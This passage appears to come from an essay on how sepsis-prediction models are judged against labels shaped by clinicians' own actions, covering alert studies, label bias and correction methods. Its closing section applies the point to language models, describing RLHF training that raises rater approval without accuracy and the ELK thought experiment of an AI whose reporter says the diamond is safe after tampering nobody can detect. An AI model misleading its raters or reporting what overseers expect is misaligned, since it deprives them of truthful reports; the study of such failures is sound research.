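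The number of labelled patients also rose by about 11 percent, from 7.2 a day before the launch (5,065 in total) to 7.9 a day after it (1,152 in total). Deaths among them stayed at roughly 0.75 a day. If the alert led doctors to culture and treat some patients with milder illness, those patients would have joined the Sepsis-3 group and lowered its death rate even if the alert saved no lives. The increase amounts to about 110 additional patients, and about 90 extra survivors would be enough to explain the whole fall in the death rate from 10.3 to 9.5 percent.

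The increase could have more innocent explanations. The months after the launch ran from December to April, when respiratory infections are common, and the departments may have been busier. Patients in the two periods also had the same median organ-failure score and lactate level at onset. This is some evidence against an influx of mild cases, though an extra 11 percent would barely change a median.

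The improvement in treatment was modest for such a large effect on survival. The share of patients who received antibiotics on time was 84.6 percent, compared with a predicted 82.8 percent. That difference amounts to about 21 of the 1,152 patients, while an estimated 22 lives were saved. Unless timely antibiotics saved nearly all of those 21 patients, most of the benefit came from something else, such as better use of fluids or faster treatment of patients who would have met the time limit anyway.

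Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, reported a still larger effect from Epic's first model at a hospital in Greenville, South Carolina. They first ran the model without showing clinicians its alerts, then showed them alerts at a threshold of 5. Among patients who reached the threshold before receiving suitable antibiotics, mortality fell from 24.3 to 15.9 percent. After adjustment, the odds of a sepsis-related death were 44 percent lower.

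Cull's team identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, so a change in coding could also have contributed. A doctor who has just seen a sepsis alert may be more likely to write "sepsis" in the notes, and the hospital then bills for it. But coding alone would explain the fall in mortality from 24.3 to 15.9 percent only if it added 53 patients for every 100 in the earlier group, and all 53 survived. Other changes at the hospital between the two periods could also have lowered mortality, and Cull and colleagues call their study "hypothesis generating".

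Hospitals usually introduce other measures along with sepsis software. Arabi, Al-Dorzi and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system*, studied an alert that a Saudi hospital launched together with staff education, standard sets of orders and text messages. The hospital added a sepsis response team in a later phase. Because the alert was launched with these other measures, its effect could not be separated from theirs.

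Combining such studies gives a more precise average but does not remove an error they share. AONL's *Sepsis alert systems in EDs tied to improved outcomes, study finds* reports a pooled analysis of 22 studies and 19,580 patients in which alerts in emergency departments were associated with a 19 percent lower risk of death. If alerts tend to increase the number of patients labelled septic, they could bias many of the studies in the same direction. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of screening tools in British hospitals, reduces this problem by following the much wider group of patients who had any of a list of codes that might indicate sepsis. A doctor's choice between writing "pneumonia" and "sepsis" therefore has less influence on who is counted.

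### Fast and slow responses to the same alert

Another common comparison includes only patients who had an alert and groups them by how quickly staff responded. The best-known example is TREWS, a system at Johns Hopkins that prompts clinicians to evaluate each alert and confirm whether they suspect sepsis. Boussina and colleagues summarize the main study, by Adams and colleagues, as finding lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays when a provider confirmed the alert. The study compared patients by how promptly the provider did so. Scientific American described the project as allowing staff "to begin treatments nearly two hours sooner", which treats the association as an effect of the software.

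However, clinicians do not confirm alerts at random. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with an alert, half have textbook sepsis and a 10 percent risk of death, while the other half have vague symptoms, several other illnesses and a 20 percent risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 percent of the alerts in the first half and 40 percent in the second, but prompt confirmation does not affect any patient's survival.

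| | Textbook sepsis | Vague symptoms | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation | 400 | 200 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 13.3% |
| Late or no confirmation | 100 | 300 | 10 + 60 = 70 | 17.5% |

Prompt confirmation appears to lower mortality by 4.2 percentage points, although it prevented no deaths. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences between patients, such as age and organ failure, but not for how ill a patient looked to the nurse. If clinicians instead respond fastest to patients who are close to death, the bias can reverse and a useful alert may appear to do harm.

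The comparison also includes no patients without an alert. Even if prompt treatment saves lives, the clinicians who confirmed alerts quickly might have been about to treat the patient anyway. The TREWS figures would then measure the benefit of a quick doctor rather than of the software.

The same difficulty affects one of the COMPOSER results. Nurses could answer an alert by choosing from a list, and more than half the time they chose to notify a doctor immediately. Boussina and colleagues estimated that an 80-year-old man with a typical burden of illness would receive antibiotics 7.7 hours after triage if the nurse chose that answer, and 14.5 hours after if the nurse answered that no infection was suspected. They adjusted for age and several measures of illness, but a nurse who suspects no infection usually has a reason, and the doctor may delay antibiotics for the same reason.

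### Benefit and foresight

Whether an alert helps patients is a separate question from whether the model detects something clinicians have missed. Suppose the invented hip patient's doctor had prescribed the antibiotic at 11:45, but the drug was still in the pharmacy when the alert came at noon. The alert would have repeated what the doctor already believed, but it could still have brought a second nurse to the bedside and the drug up from the pharmacy an hour sooner. Hospitals often have delays between deciding on a treatment and giving it, and a reminder can shorten them.

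SCREEN's alert predicted little. It flagged patients who were already breathing fast or had low blood pressure, based on readings the nurses had taken themselves. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the hospitals trained staff on the alerts and expected nurses and doctors to acknowledge and document them. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* suggests that better communication between nurses and the medical team may have improved care, and this may be how the alerts saved lives, if they did.

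In the Michigan records, Epic's first model ranked patients no better than chance before treatment, yet one small trial and the Greenville study found better outcomes with it. These results are compatible, because the model could have helped by speeding up care for patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis. It was fair for Epic to respond to the accuracy studies with evidence of benefit, but that evidence does not refute the criticism that the model relied on clinicians' suspicion.

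A model that does predict events in advance can still fail because nobody acts on its predictions. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* compares two studies of a single model that predicts nausea after surgery. The software showed anesthesiologists the risk in both studies but recommended what to do in only one, and the results were very different. For sepsis, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, concludes that the main obstacle may have moved from building models to fitting them into clinical work.

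An alert can also change treatment without changing outcomes. *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems* describes a warning system for patients outside intensive care. Doctors escalated antibiotics for 36.0 percent of flagged patients in the alert group, compared with 23.8 percent in the control group. They also gave the alert group more fluids and oxygen. Mortality, transfers to intensive care and length of stay were similar in the two groups. The patients may not have needed the extra treatment, or the study may have been too small to detect its benefit.

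Small benefits are very hard to detect. For patients whom the model flags before anyone has treated them,

deaths prevented = patients flagged × share treated sooner because of the alert × reduction in the risk of death from earlier treatment

Suppose that 1,000 patients have sepsis, 100 would die without an alert, and a model flags 240 of the 1,000 before treatment. Staff treat 120 of those flagged sooner because of the alert, which lowers their risk of death by 5 percentage points. This prevents six deaths, so mortality falls from 10.0 to 9.4 percent. A simple randomized trial would need about 38,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this reduction. A trial of a few hundred patients that finds no benefit is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot flag sepsis before treatment, and it is no evidence that the model's label leaked.

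### How alerts change the labels

An alert that clinicians can see affects the records that researchers later use to judge it. A doctor may respond to the alert by ordering a culture and starting an antibiotic. If the patient also has organ dysfunction from any cause, these actions meet the remaining criteria for the sepsis label, and the evaluator counts the alert as correct.

A hypothetical alert that flags patients at random isolates the effect. Of a hospital's 1,000 patients, 150 have organ dysfunction. The alert flags 200 patients, 30 of whom have organ dysfunction. Without seeing any alerts, doctors culture and treat half of the patients with organ dysfunction. When the alerts are live, doctors treat more of the flagged patients who have organ dysfunction and treat everyone else as before.

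| | Silent: doctors treat 50% | Live: doctors treat 60% of those flagged | Live: doctors treat 90% of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with a sepsis label | 15 | 18 | 27 |
| All patients with a sepsis label | 75 | 78 | 87 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.5% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| Sensitivity | 20% | 23% | 31% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The alert contains no information in any of the columns, yet its apparent accuracy rises as doctors trust it more. Discarding scores after the first order, the test that exposed the problem with Epic's first model, does not correct this, because the alert caused the order and so came before it. The false successes would also have a reasonable lead time.

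If a model uses clinicians' orders as inputs, an alert that prompts an order can also raise the model's later scores. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* evaluates a model whose score rises by an unknown amount after an antibiotic order, so it uses the score from 15 minutes before the first order for an antibiotic or culture. This removes the inflation from the inputs but not the alert's effect on the labels.

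The middle column of the table is probably the more realistic. In SCREEN, 60.3 percent of patients with visible alerts had a blood culture during their ward stay, compared with 49.9 percent of those with hidden alerts. The share given new antibiotics was also higher, at 80.8 percent compared with 72.2 percent. Increases of this size would have only a small effect on the AUROC in the example.

Even this increase may not all be due to the alerts. The rule flagged 14.6 percent of admissions when its alerts were visible and 17.6 percent when they were not. Patients with both an alert and a culture made up 8.8 percent of all admissions in each group. The flagged patients in the group with visible alerts may have been more obviously infected, perhaps because of the pandemic.

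Results from other hospitals show no consistent pattern. One early warning system in the review of centralized management systems raised the share of patients with identified sepsis from 3.5 to 3.8 percent. In San Francisco, 33 percent of patients in the model group received a sepsis code, compared with 27 percent of the control group. The model group had slightly fewer cultures and antibiotics, but received them earlier. Wong and colleagues reported that the sepsis rate stayed steady after Epic's second model went live, but this is a weak test of whether alerts change the rate, because the first model had been sending alerts at the same hospitals until then and may already have changed it.

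Successful treatment distorts the labels in the opposite direction, by making correct warnings look like false alarms. Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026), using a published hospital model whose alerts triggered extra treatment that sometimes worked. The model's measured AUROC fell substantially although its predictions had not changed. In another simulation, raising the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points made the measured positive predictive value wrong by about 65 percent of its true value.

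Alerts from a live model can distort sepsis labels by prompting extra cultures and antibiotics, and by leading to early treatment that prevents organ failure. The model can therefore look better or worse than it is, and the records alone do not show which.

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction for the second distortion. Let D be the recorded event, A* an alert, and C the change that the model caused in the overall rate of the event, which is negative if it prevented some. The positive predictive value the model would have had without anyone acting on it is

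P(D | A*) − C / P(A*)

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients and 30 of those flagged have the event, so its measured positive predictive value is 30 percent. If treatment prompted by the alerts prevented another 20 events, C is −0.02 and P(A*) is 0.10. The corrected value is 0.30 + 0.02/0.10, or 50 percent.

Finding C is the hard part, because it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, which requires the record to contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. The method also assumes one yes-or-no prediction per patient, while Epic's models score each patient many times. Finally, it assumes that the intervention and the outcome are separate, but in sepsis they overlap, because the antibiotic that might prevent the event is also part of the event's definition.

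Hiding the scores for a random selection of patients avoids these assumptions. *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (Sjövall and Persson, 2022) describes a trial at a hospital in Malmö that randomly assigned 305 patients to two groups. The algorithm made predictions for all of them, but its alerts were displayed for only one group. Researchers can use the other group to measure the algorithm's accuracy when nobody reacts to it, and comparing the two groups can show whether the alerts help. Ansari and colleagues object that permanently withholding scores becomes hard to defend once a model is part of standard care. This objection is strongest when there is good evidence that the model works, and few sepsis models have such evidence.

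The distortions also carry over into the next model if a hospital trains it on records from when alerts were in use. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (ACP Internist, 2023) describes a simulation with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions, in which models that predicted death or kidney injury could worsen their own later performance and that of other models. A model for predicting death lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after retraining, according to *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (HealthDay, 2023).

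Alerts from Epic's first model may have affected the labels used to train its second. All four of Wong's health systems trained the second model on their own past records and had used the first model's alerts before the switch. If the training records came from those years, some of the positive labels exist because an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture. A hospital could test how much this matters by recording which patients had a visible alert, leaving them out of the training data, and checking whether the resulting model ranks patients differently.

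## Studies that check the label against an independent outcome

Sepsis labels depend on which patients doctors culture and treat, even when the doctors see no alerts. To measure what the labels miss, researchers need evidence of illness that does not come from those same decisions. Such evidence is easier to find outside sepsis, and studies of health spending, heart attacks and knee pain show what it can reveal and what its drawbacks are.

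### Health spending as a measure of need

Many American health systems run programs that give extra nursing help and appointments to patients with complex needs. They choose patients partly with commercial algorithms, which score about 200 million people a year by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not take race as an input. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next, as a proxy for health need.

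Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs, which the algorithm used as its label. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions in the hospital's records. At the score that led to automatic enrollment, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

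This happened because health systems spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. A model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce that difference. To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the enrollment threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

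They also trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
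| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

This experiment isolates the effect of the label better than most of those on sepsis, where a new labeling rule usually also changed which patients were in the test. The models differed only modestly in accuracy, but the choice of label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

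Doctors who saw the scores corrected little of the bias. They could decide whether to enroll patients who scored above the middle of the range, and 19.2 percent of the people enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3 percent if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9 percent if the patients with the worst predicted health at each score had been chosen.

The main objection is that the measure of health comes from the same health system as the spending. A chronic condition counts only if somebody diagnosed it. If Black patients saw doctors less often, some of their illnesses would be missing from the records, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one. The laboratory results could overstate the gap if doctors tested Black patients only when they were already quite ill. The study also kept the health systems' assumption that extra nursing would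 help the sickest patients most, which may not be true.

These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to have created it, because diagnoses, blood pressure and several blood tests all showed a gap in the same direction. An imperfect second measure can still reveal a faulty label if its errors have different causes from the label's errors.

### Heart attacks among patients whom nobody tested

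Emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a blocked artery in the heart. The test result is a selective label, since nobody knows what the test would have found in the other patients. In the 2022 version of their heart attack study, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used later events as partial evidence about the untested patients.

Researchers trained a model to predict a patient's risk from what was known at the visit. Doctors tested many patients with a low predicted risk, and those tests seldom led to useful treatment. Doctors also left some patients with a high predicted risk untested, and these patients went on to have heart attacks and other serious events, including death. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (Obermeyer, 2023) estimates that up to 90 percent of tests are wasted, while missed heart attacks are still the leading malpractice claim.

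A later heart attack does not prove that the doctor was wrong not to test the patient. The doctor may have known that the patient was too frail for surgery, or have seen something reassuring that wasn't in the record. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the fact that doctors on some emergency shifts test more readily than doctors on others, and that patients don't choose which shift they arrive on.

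Suppose two shifts each see 1,000 patients with a high predicted risk. The first shift tests 200 of them, and 60 of the 1,000 die within a year. The second tests 400, and 50 die. If the patients are alike and the shifts differ only in how much they test, the 200 extra tests prevented 10 deaths, or one for every 20 tests. If the first shift had been right to test fewer patients, both shifts would have had about the same number of deaths. In the real data, this comparison supported the conclusion that doctors were failing to test patients who would have benefited.

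The calculation fails if shifts that test more also give better care in other ways, for example because they have more staff. It also relies only on patients whom one shift would test and another would not. If no doctor would test a certain kind of patient, the calculation has no difference in testing between shifts to use for that kind of patient.

The doctors made systematic mistakes. They seemed to use a simpler model of risk than the data supported, and they gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. An AI model trained on doctors' actions would learn to repeat such mistakes. The heart attack study is good evidence that doctors make them even with a dangerous illness they know well.

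Even for heart attacks, someone has to choose which measurement counts as the true outcome. Obermeyer asks whether an AI model of heart attacks predicts troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, or a particular change on the electrocardiogram. Sepsis is harder to confirm afterwards because it leaves less evidence. The record of a patient who recovers from untreated sepsis may look like that of someone who had a bad viral infection. A patient who dies often had other illnesses that could explain the death.

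Researchers could still use the comparison between shifts, because doctors also differ in how readily they take cultures and give antibiotics. The comparison would show whether treating more of the doubtful cases saves lives, but it would need very many patients and would not identify which patients had sepsis.

### Knee pain that X-ray grades did not explain

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on a five-point scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. This is the usual label for AI models that analyze these images, but the grades vary from one reader to another. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* cites reliability of 0.56 to 0.80 between readers, and of 0.26 to 0.88 when the same reader grades an image twice.

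Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays received the same grade from a radiologist. Many researchers had attributed this difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress. To test this explanation, a research team trained a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray, without using the radiologist's grade. They had X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and they set aside 1,295 of them for testing.

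In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the difference was 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for 9 percent of the original gap. Among patients with the same score from the network, the difference was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43 percent. Some of the unexplained pain evidently had a visible cause in the knee that the standard grade did not count.

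When trained without Black patients, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the difference as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on mixed groups of the same size.

Pain depends on much more than the state of a joint, so the network might have predicted it by recognizing from the image that a patient was heavy or belonged to a group that reports more pain. The researchers found no sign that it worked by estimating body weight, and it still predicted pain better than the grades did within racial and income groups. But they could not establish which features of the knee it used, and it explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the grades.

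There is also no proof that the network's findings would improve treatment. Using its scores in place of the grades would have raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11 to 22 percent, but nobody has shown that surgery would relieve the additional patients' pain.

This design could find overlooked patients because the project X-rayed everyone's knees and asked everyone about pain, whether or not a doctor was concerned. Sepsis has no equivalent of the pain score. Patients can report feeling terrible, but influenza can also cause that, and patients with severe sepsis may be too confused to report anything.

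### Expert review of suspected sepsis

Developers of sepsis models can instead ask experts to decide afterwards which patients had sepsis. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024) did this in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* to test Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. In April 2024, the ImmunoScore became the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis that the US Food and Drug Administration authorized for sale.

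The ImmunoScore uses up to 22 inputs, including age, vital signs and blood tests, to estimate the chance that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. The developers deliberately left out treatments and clinicians' subjective judgments, so an antibiotic order cannot raise the score. They trained the model on 2,366 patients, using labels a computer assigned with the Sepsis-3 rule. For the test patients, clinicians who had probably not treated them read the complete charts and decided whether each patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The AUROC was 0.80 for 393 new patients from the original hospitals and 0.81 for 698 patients from other hospitals.

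Everyone in the study already had an order for a blood culture, which Bhargava and colleagues used as their sign that a doctor suspected infection. Part of A in the formula A × O is therefore the same for every patient, so the model cannot score well by predicting whom doctors will culture. The test is also harder than most tests of hospital alerts because it leaves out the many emergency patients who are plainly not infected.

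For the same reason, the study contains no evidence about patients whom nobody suspected of having an infection. Bhargava and colleagues intend the tool for patients whose doctors already suspect one, and contrast it with systems that screen everyone. The tool therefore does not need to find unsuspected patients, but its accuracy is not evidence that a screening model would find them.

The score sorts patients into four bands. The results from the other hospitals were as follows:

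| Risk band | Patients | Judged to have sepsis within 24 hours | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 (3.0%) | 0 |
| Medium | 157 | 20 (12.7%) | 3 (1.9%) |
| High | 276 | 101 (36.6%) | 24 (8.7%) |
| Very high | 33 | 23 (69.7%) | 6 (18.2%) |

The last column does not depend on the reviewers' opinions, so it is a useful check that the bands reflect how ill the patients were. It is not evidence that the bands reflect sepsis specifically, because a good general measure of severity would produce a similar pattern.

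Expert review did not completely remove the label's circularity either, because creatinine, platelets and bilirubin are inputs to the ImmunoScore and also part of the organ-failure score that the reviewers had to apply. This matters most for the 99 patients with sepsis who already met the definition when they entered the study. The AUROC was 0.84 for identifying them and 0.76 (margin of error 0.68 to 0.84) for identifying the 52 who met it later. The lower figure is a better guide to how well the tool forecasts sepsis.

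The reviewers had the whole chart, so they could see how the illness developed and could decide that a patient whom a doctor had cultured as a precaution had no infection. But they also read the treating doctors' notes and decisions, so a confident diagnosis in the chart may have influenced their own. Hiding those notes from a second set of reviewers would show how much. It would also help to know how often reviewers agreed, because specialists in the survey by Rhee and colleagues split evenly over a written case.

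Recent guidelines for medical prediction models cover some of these points. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist, researchers should define the outcome, explain why they chose it, and state how and when they assessed it and whether they did so consistently across social groups. If the assessment requires judgment, they should also describe the assessors and any steps they took to blind them. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging the risk of bias, covers whether researchers determined the outcome independently of the model's inputs. These requirements are sensible, and many sepsis studies would struggle to meet the last one. But a developer can report a label in full and still not know how many cases it misses.

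### Cases that triage staff had not flagged

One study seems to come close to finding patients with unsuspected sepsis. In *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, Brann, Sterling and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about a million visits to four emergency departments. The model used each patient's age, sex and vital signs, and the one to three sentences that a triage nurse writes when the patient arrives. A language model converted each note into a list of numbers, and boosted decision trees combined these with the other inputs.

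The test data included 3,821 visits with sepsis. In 1,671 of them, staff had ordered a blood culture or a standard set of sepsis tests within 30 minutes of triage, and the model flagged 97.5 percent of these. In the other 2,150, staff had ordered neither in that time, and the model flagged 1,635 (76 percent).

The 2,150 patients in the second figure were those whom staff had not screened within half an hour, and many of them were probably still waiting their turn. The typical patient with sepsis had a first blood count 43 minutes after arrival. A patient whose doctor ordered a culture in minute 35 would have counted as "not screened".

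All 2,150 patients also had a sepsis label, so the hospital's records eventually contained enough evidence of a severe infection. A health system committee had supplied physician-reviewed labels for 7,663 patients, and Brann and colleagues used clinical data to extend the committee's definition to the rest. The results were similar with the CDC's definition. Under either definition, most patients whose infection the staff never recognized would be missing from the 2,150.

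The nurse's note can also contain suspicion. Brann and colleagues consider it an advantage that experienced nurses can convey an overall impression that numbers do not capture. This is reasonable if the goal is to pass a nurse's worry to a doctor sooner. However, some of the patients whom staff "had not screened" may already have worried the nurse who wrote the note. Removing words such as "sepsis" and "infection" from the notes and retesting the model would give some idea of how much it relies on them.

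The model did better on patients whom staff screened quickly than on the others, just as Epic's first model did better on patients who received antibiotics in time. The model also flagged about 15 percent of patients without sepsis, or nearly 16,000 visits in the test data. That is about ten false alarms for each of the 1,635 unscreened patients it identified.

Brann, who works for a software company, and colleagues also measured timing. For 36 percent of visits with sepsis, either the model raised an alert at least three hours before the first order for an intravenous antibiotic, or there was no such order in the first 12 hours. Separating these two groups would help, because patients who went 12 hours without an antibiotic order are closer to those who most need an early warning. Even for these patients, though, the label required some later evidence of infection.

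### Estimating the results of tests that nobody ordered

Researchers who cannot obtain a second measure can try to correct the label statistically. Chang and Wiens designed a method for data in which developers recorded untested patients as healthy. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between estimating missing values and retraining a model on the estimates.

Let y be 1 if a patient is ill and t be 1 if a doctor tested the patient. The recorded label is y × t, so it is always 0 for untested patients. The method works as follows:

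1. Train a first model, using only the tested patients, to estimate the probability of illness, ŷ.
2. Train a second model on everyone to estimate the probability of being tested, t̂. This model also receives a characteristic such as race that may influence doctors.
3. Give every tested patient the actual result as a target, Q. Give every untested patient the first model's current estimate as Q.
4. Retrain the first model on everyone, then return to step 3 and repeat until the estimates settle.

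The retraining in step 4 minimizes the sum, over all patients, of

L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(y × t, ŷ × t̂)

where L is a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The first term keeps the model close to the current estimates. The second compares the recorded label with the label one would expect if doctors test patients like this one with probability t̂.

For an untested patient whose current estimate is 0.50, the estimate that minimizes the sum is 0.49 if doctors nearly always overlook such patients (t̂ = 0.1) and 0.37 if they usually test them (t̂ = 0.8). The method therefore lowers estimates most where testing is common. This counteracts the original bias, which makes often-tested groups look sicker than rarely tested ones. If t̂ is 0, the second term does not change the estimate.

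The correction still assumes that tested patients represent untested patients with the same record, which is doubtful in sepsis. It also assumes that the characteristic that influences testing does not affect the illness once the model has accounted for the rest of the record. Race might violate this assumption if it is associated with, for example, an untreated chronic disease missing from the record.

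Chang and Wiens first tried the method on simulated data in which they knew who was ill. In one setting, a quarter of the people had a test, and doctors were twice as likely to test the healthier of two groups. A model that counted untested people as healthy had a median AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.787 for the new method. Training only on the tested people gave a higher median, 0.815, but its worst run scored 0.623, whereas the new method never scored below 0.768.

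They then used records of 5,301 intensive care patients from the Boston database. About 90 percent had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated the Sepsis-3 labels as the truth. They simulated a doctor who decides whom to test based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, and changed the label to "no sepsis" for every patient this doctor would not have tested. The new method had a median AUROC of 0.620 against the original labels. The next best method scored 0.593, and a model trained on the original labels scored 0.633.

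The method did nearly as well as it would have with no labels hidden, but it only had to recover labels that a simple, known rule had hidden. The original labels also came from Sepsis-3, so when Chang and Wiens measured success, they counted as healthy any patient whose infection the doctors in Boston had never suspected. They acknowledge that evaluation is inherently difficult when the truth is hard to obtain, and recommend testing such methods prospectively, for example alongside doctors as they make decisions.

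### Finding a patient whom nobody suspected

The remedies differ most in whether they could reveal a case of sepsis that every clinician overlooked.

| Remedy | Could it reveal sepsis that nobody suspected? |
|---|---|
| Another measure from the same records | Only if staff recorded signs of the illness for some other reason |
| Later deaths or complications | For groups of patients, but seldom for one person |
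| Differences between shifts or doctors | Only among patients whom some doctors would treat |
| The same measurements for everyone | Yes, if the measurements can identify sepsis |
| Expert review of suspected cases | No |
| Expert review of a random sample of all charts | Partly, since reviewers see only what staff recorded |
| Statistical correction | Only for kinds of patient whom doctors sometimes test |

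Reviewing a random sample of charts is probably the most practical of these for a hospital checking its own model. Suppose 10,000 patients have no sepsis label and the model flagged 400 of them. Experts who don't know the scores read the charts of 200 flagged patients and find 10 cases of missed sepsis, which suggests 20 among the 400. They also read 400 charts from the other 9,600 patients and find two cases, which suggests 48 among the 9,600.

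The model would then have caught about 20 of 68 missed cases. But finding two cases in 400 charts is consistent with anywhere from about 6 to 170 cases among the 9,600, so the model could have caught well over half of the missed cases or only about a tenth. Missed sepsis is rare among patients who seem well, so narrowing that range would require reviewing thousands of charts. The hospital would learn much sooner whether the model's apparent false alarms include real cases.

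Chart review cannot find an illness that left no trace in the chart. To find one, researchers would have to examine patients themselves, as research staff did for infections in the German hospital that took part in the study by Seymour and colleagues. They could randomly choose patients whose doctors do not suspect sepsis, take the same blood tests and vital signs from each at fixed times, and ask experts to judge the results without knowing what the treating doctors thought. Most of these patients would not benefit from the blood tests. If a patient's tests pointed to sepsis, the researchers would have to tell the doctor, who would treat the patient, so nobody would learn what would have happened if the case had gone unnoticed.

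## Human judgments as labels for language models

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also lack an independent record of the right answer to many of the questions they want a model to answer. They rely heavily on what people write and which answers people prefer. Like an order for a blood culture, these labels record what somebody did, so a model can do well by predicting what people will do instead of the fact they were trying to judge.

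### From ratings to rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then usually train it on demonstrations, which are answers that people wrote to sample requests. This training makes the model more likely to produce the words those people chose. If most of them are wrong about how two drugs interact, the model becomes more likely to repeat their mistake.

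Writing good answers takes a long time, so developers also collect preferences. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a number called its reward. A standard formula turns the rewards of two answers, r(a) and r(b), into a prediction about the rater:

P(rater prefers a) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

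If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance that the rater picks answer a is 50 percent. If the reward for a is higher by 1, the chance is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. A reward model estimates how likely a rater is to approve of an answer, just as a sepsis model estimates how likely a clinician is to act.

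Whether the answer is correct affects the result only through the rater's reaction:

P(approve) = P(correct) × P(approve | correct) + P(wrong) × P(approve | wrong)

Suppose a model can answer hard questions cautiously or confidently. Its cautious answers are correct 80 percent of the time, and raters approve of 70 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Its confident answers are correct 60 percent of the time, but raters approve of 90 percent of the correct ones and 75 percent of the wrong ones. Overall, raters approve of 62 percent of the cautious answers and 84 percent of the confident ones. A reward model that predicts the raters' approval perfectly will therefore give the confident answers higher scores on average, even though they are wrong twice as often.

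In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF could raise people's approval of a model's answers without making the answers more accurate.

Karandeep Singh told University of Michigan IHPI that Epic had in essence built its first sepsis model to "predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians", which is close to a description of a reward model. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use Epic's model as a warning about AI in general, because the model's inputs included antibiotics that doctors had already prescribed. They argue that such errors are hard to catch in complex models, but they do not extend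 the argument to human ratings.

### Two reporters with the same score

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered a system that has information its raters lack. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it predicts what the cameras will show after a given series of actions, and the AI picks the actions whose predicted video people rate best. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, the video can look just as good as one in which the diamond is safe. The AI can predict such a video only if its calculations somehow represent the tampering.

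One remedy is to train an extra component, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" converts the AI's information about the vault into human terms, while a "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video.

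If people answer 1,000 training questions correctly, both reporters score 100 percent and training favors neither. If people get 20 wrong, the translator scores 98 percent and the simulator still scores 100, so training favors the simulator. For the same reason, an evaluator with only a sepsis label would prefer a copy of the clinicians to a perfect detector. The reporters differ most after tampering that no person could notice, when the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

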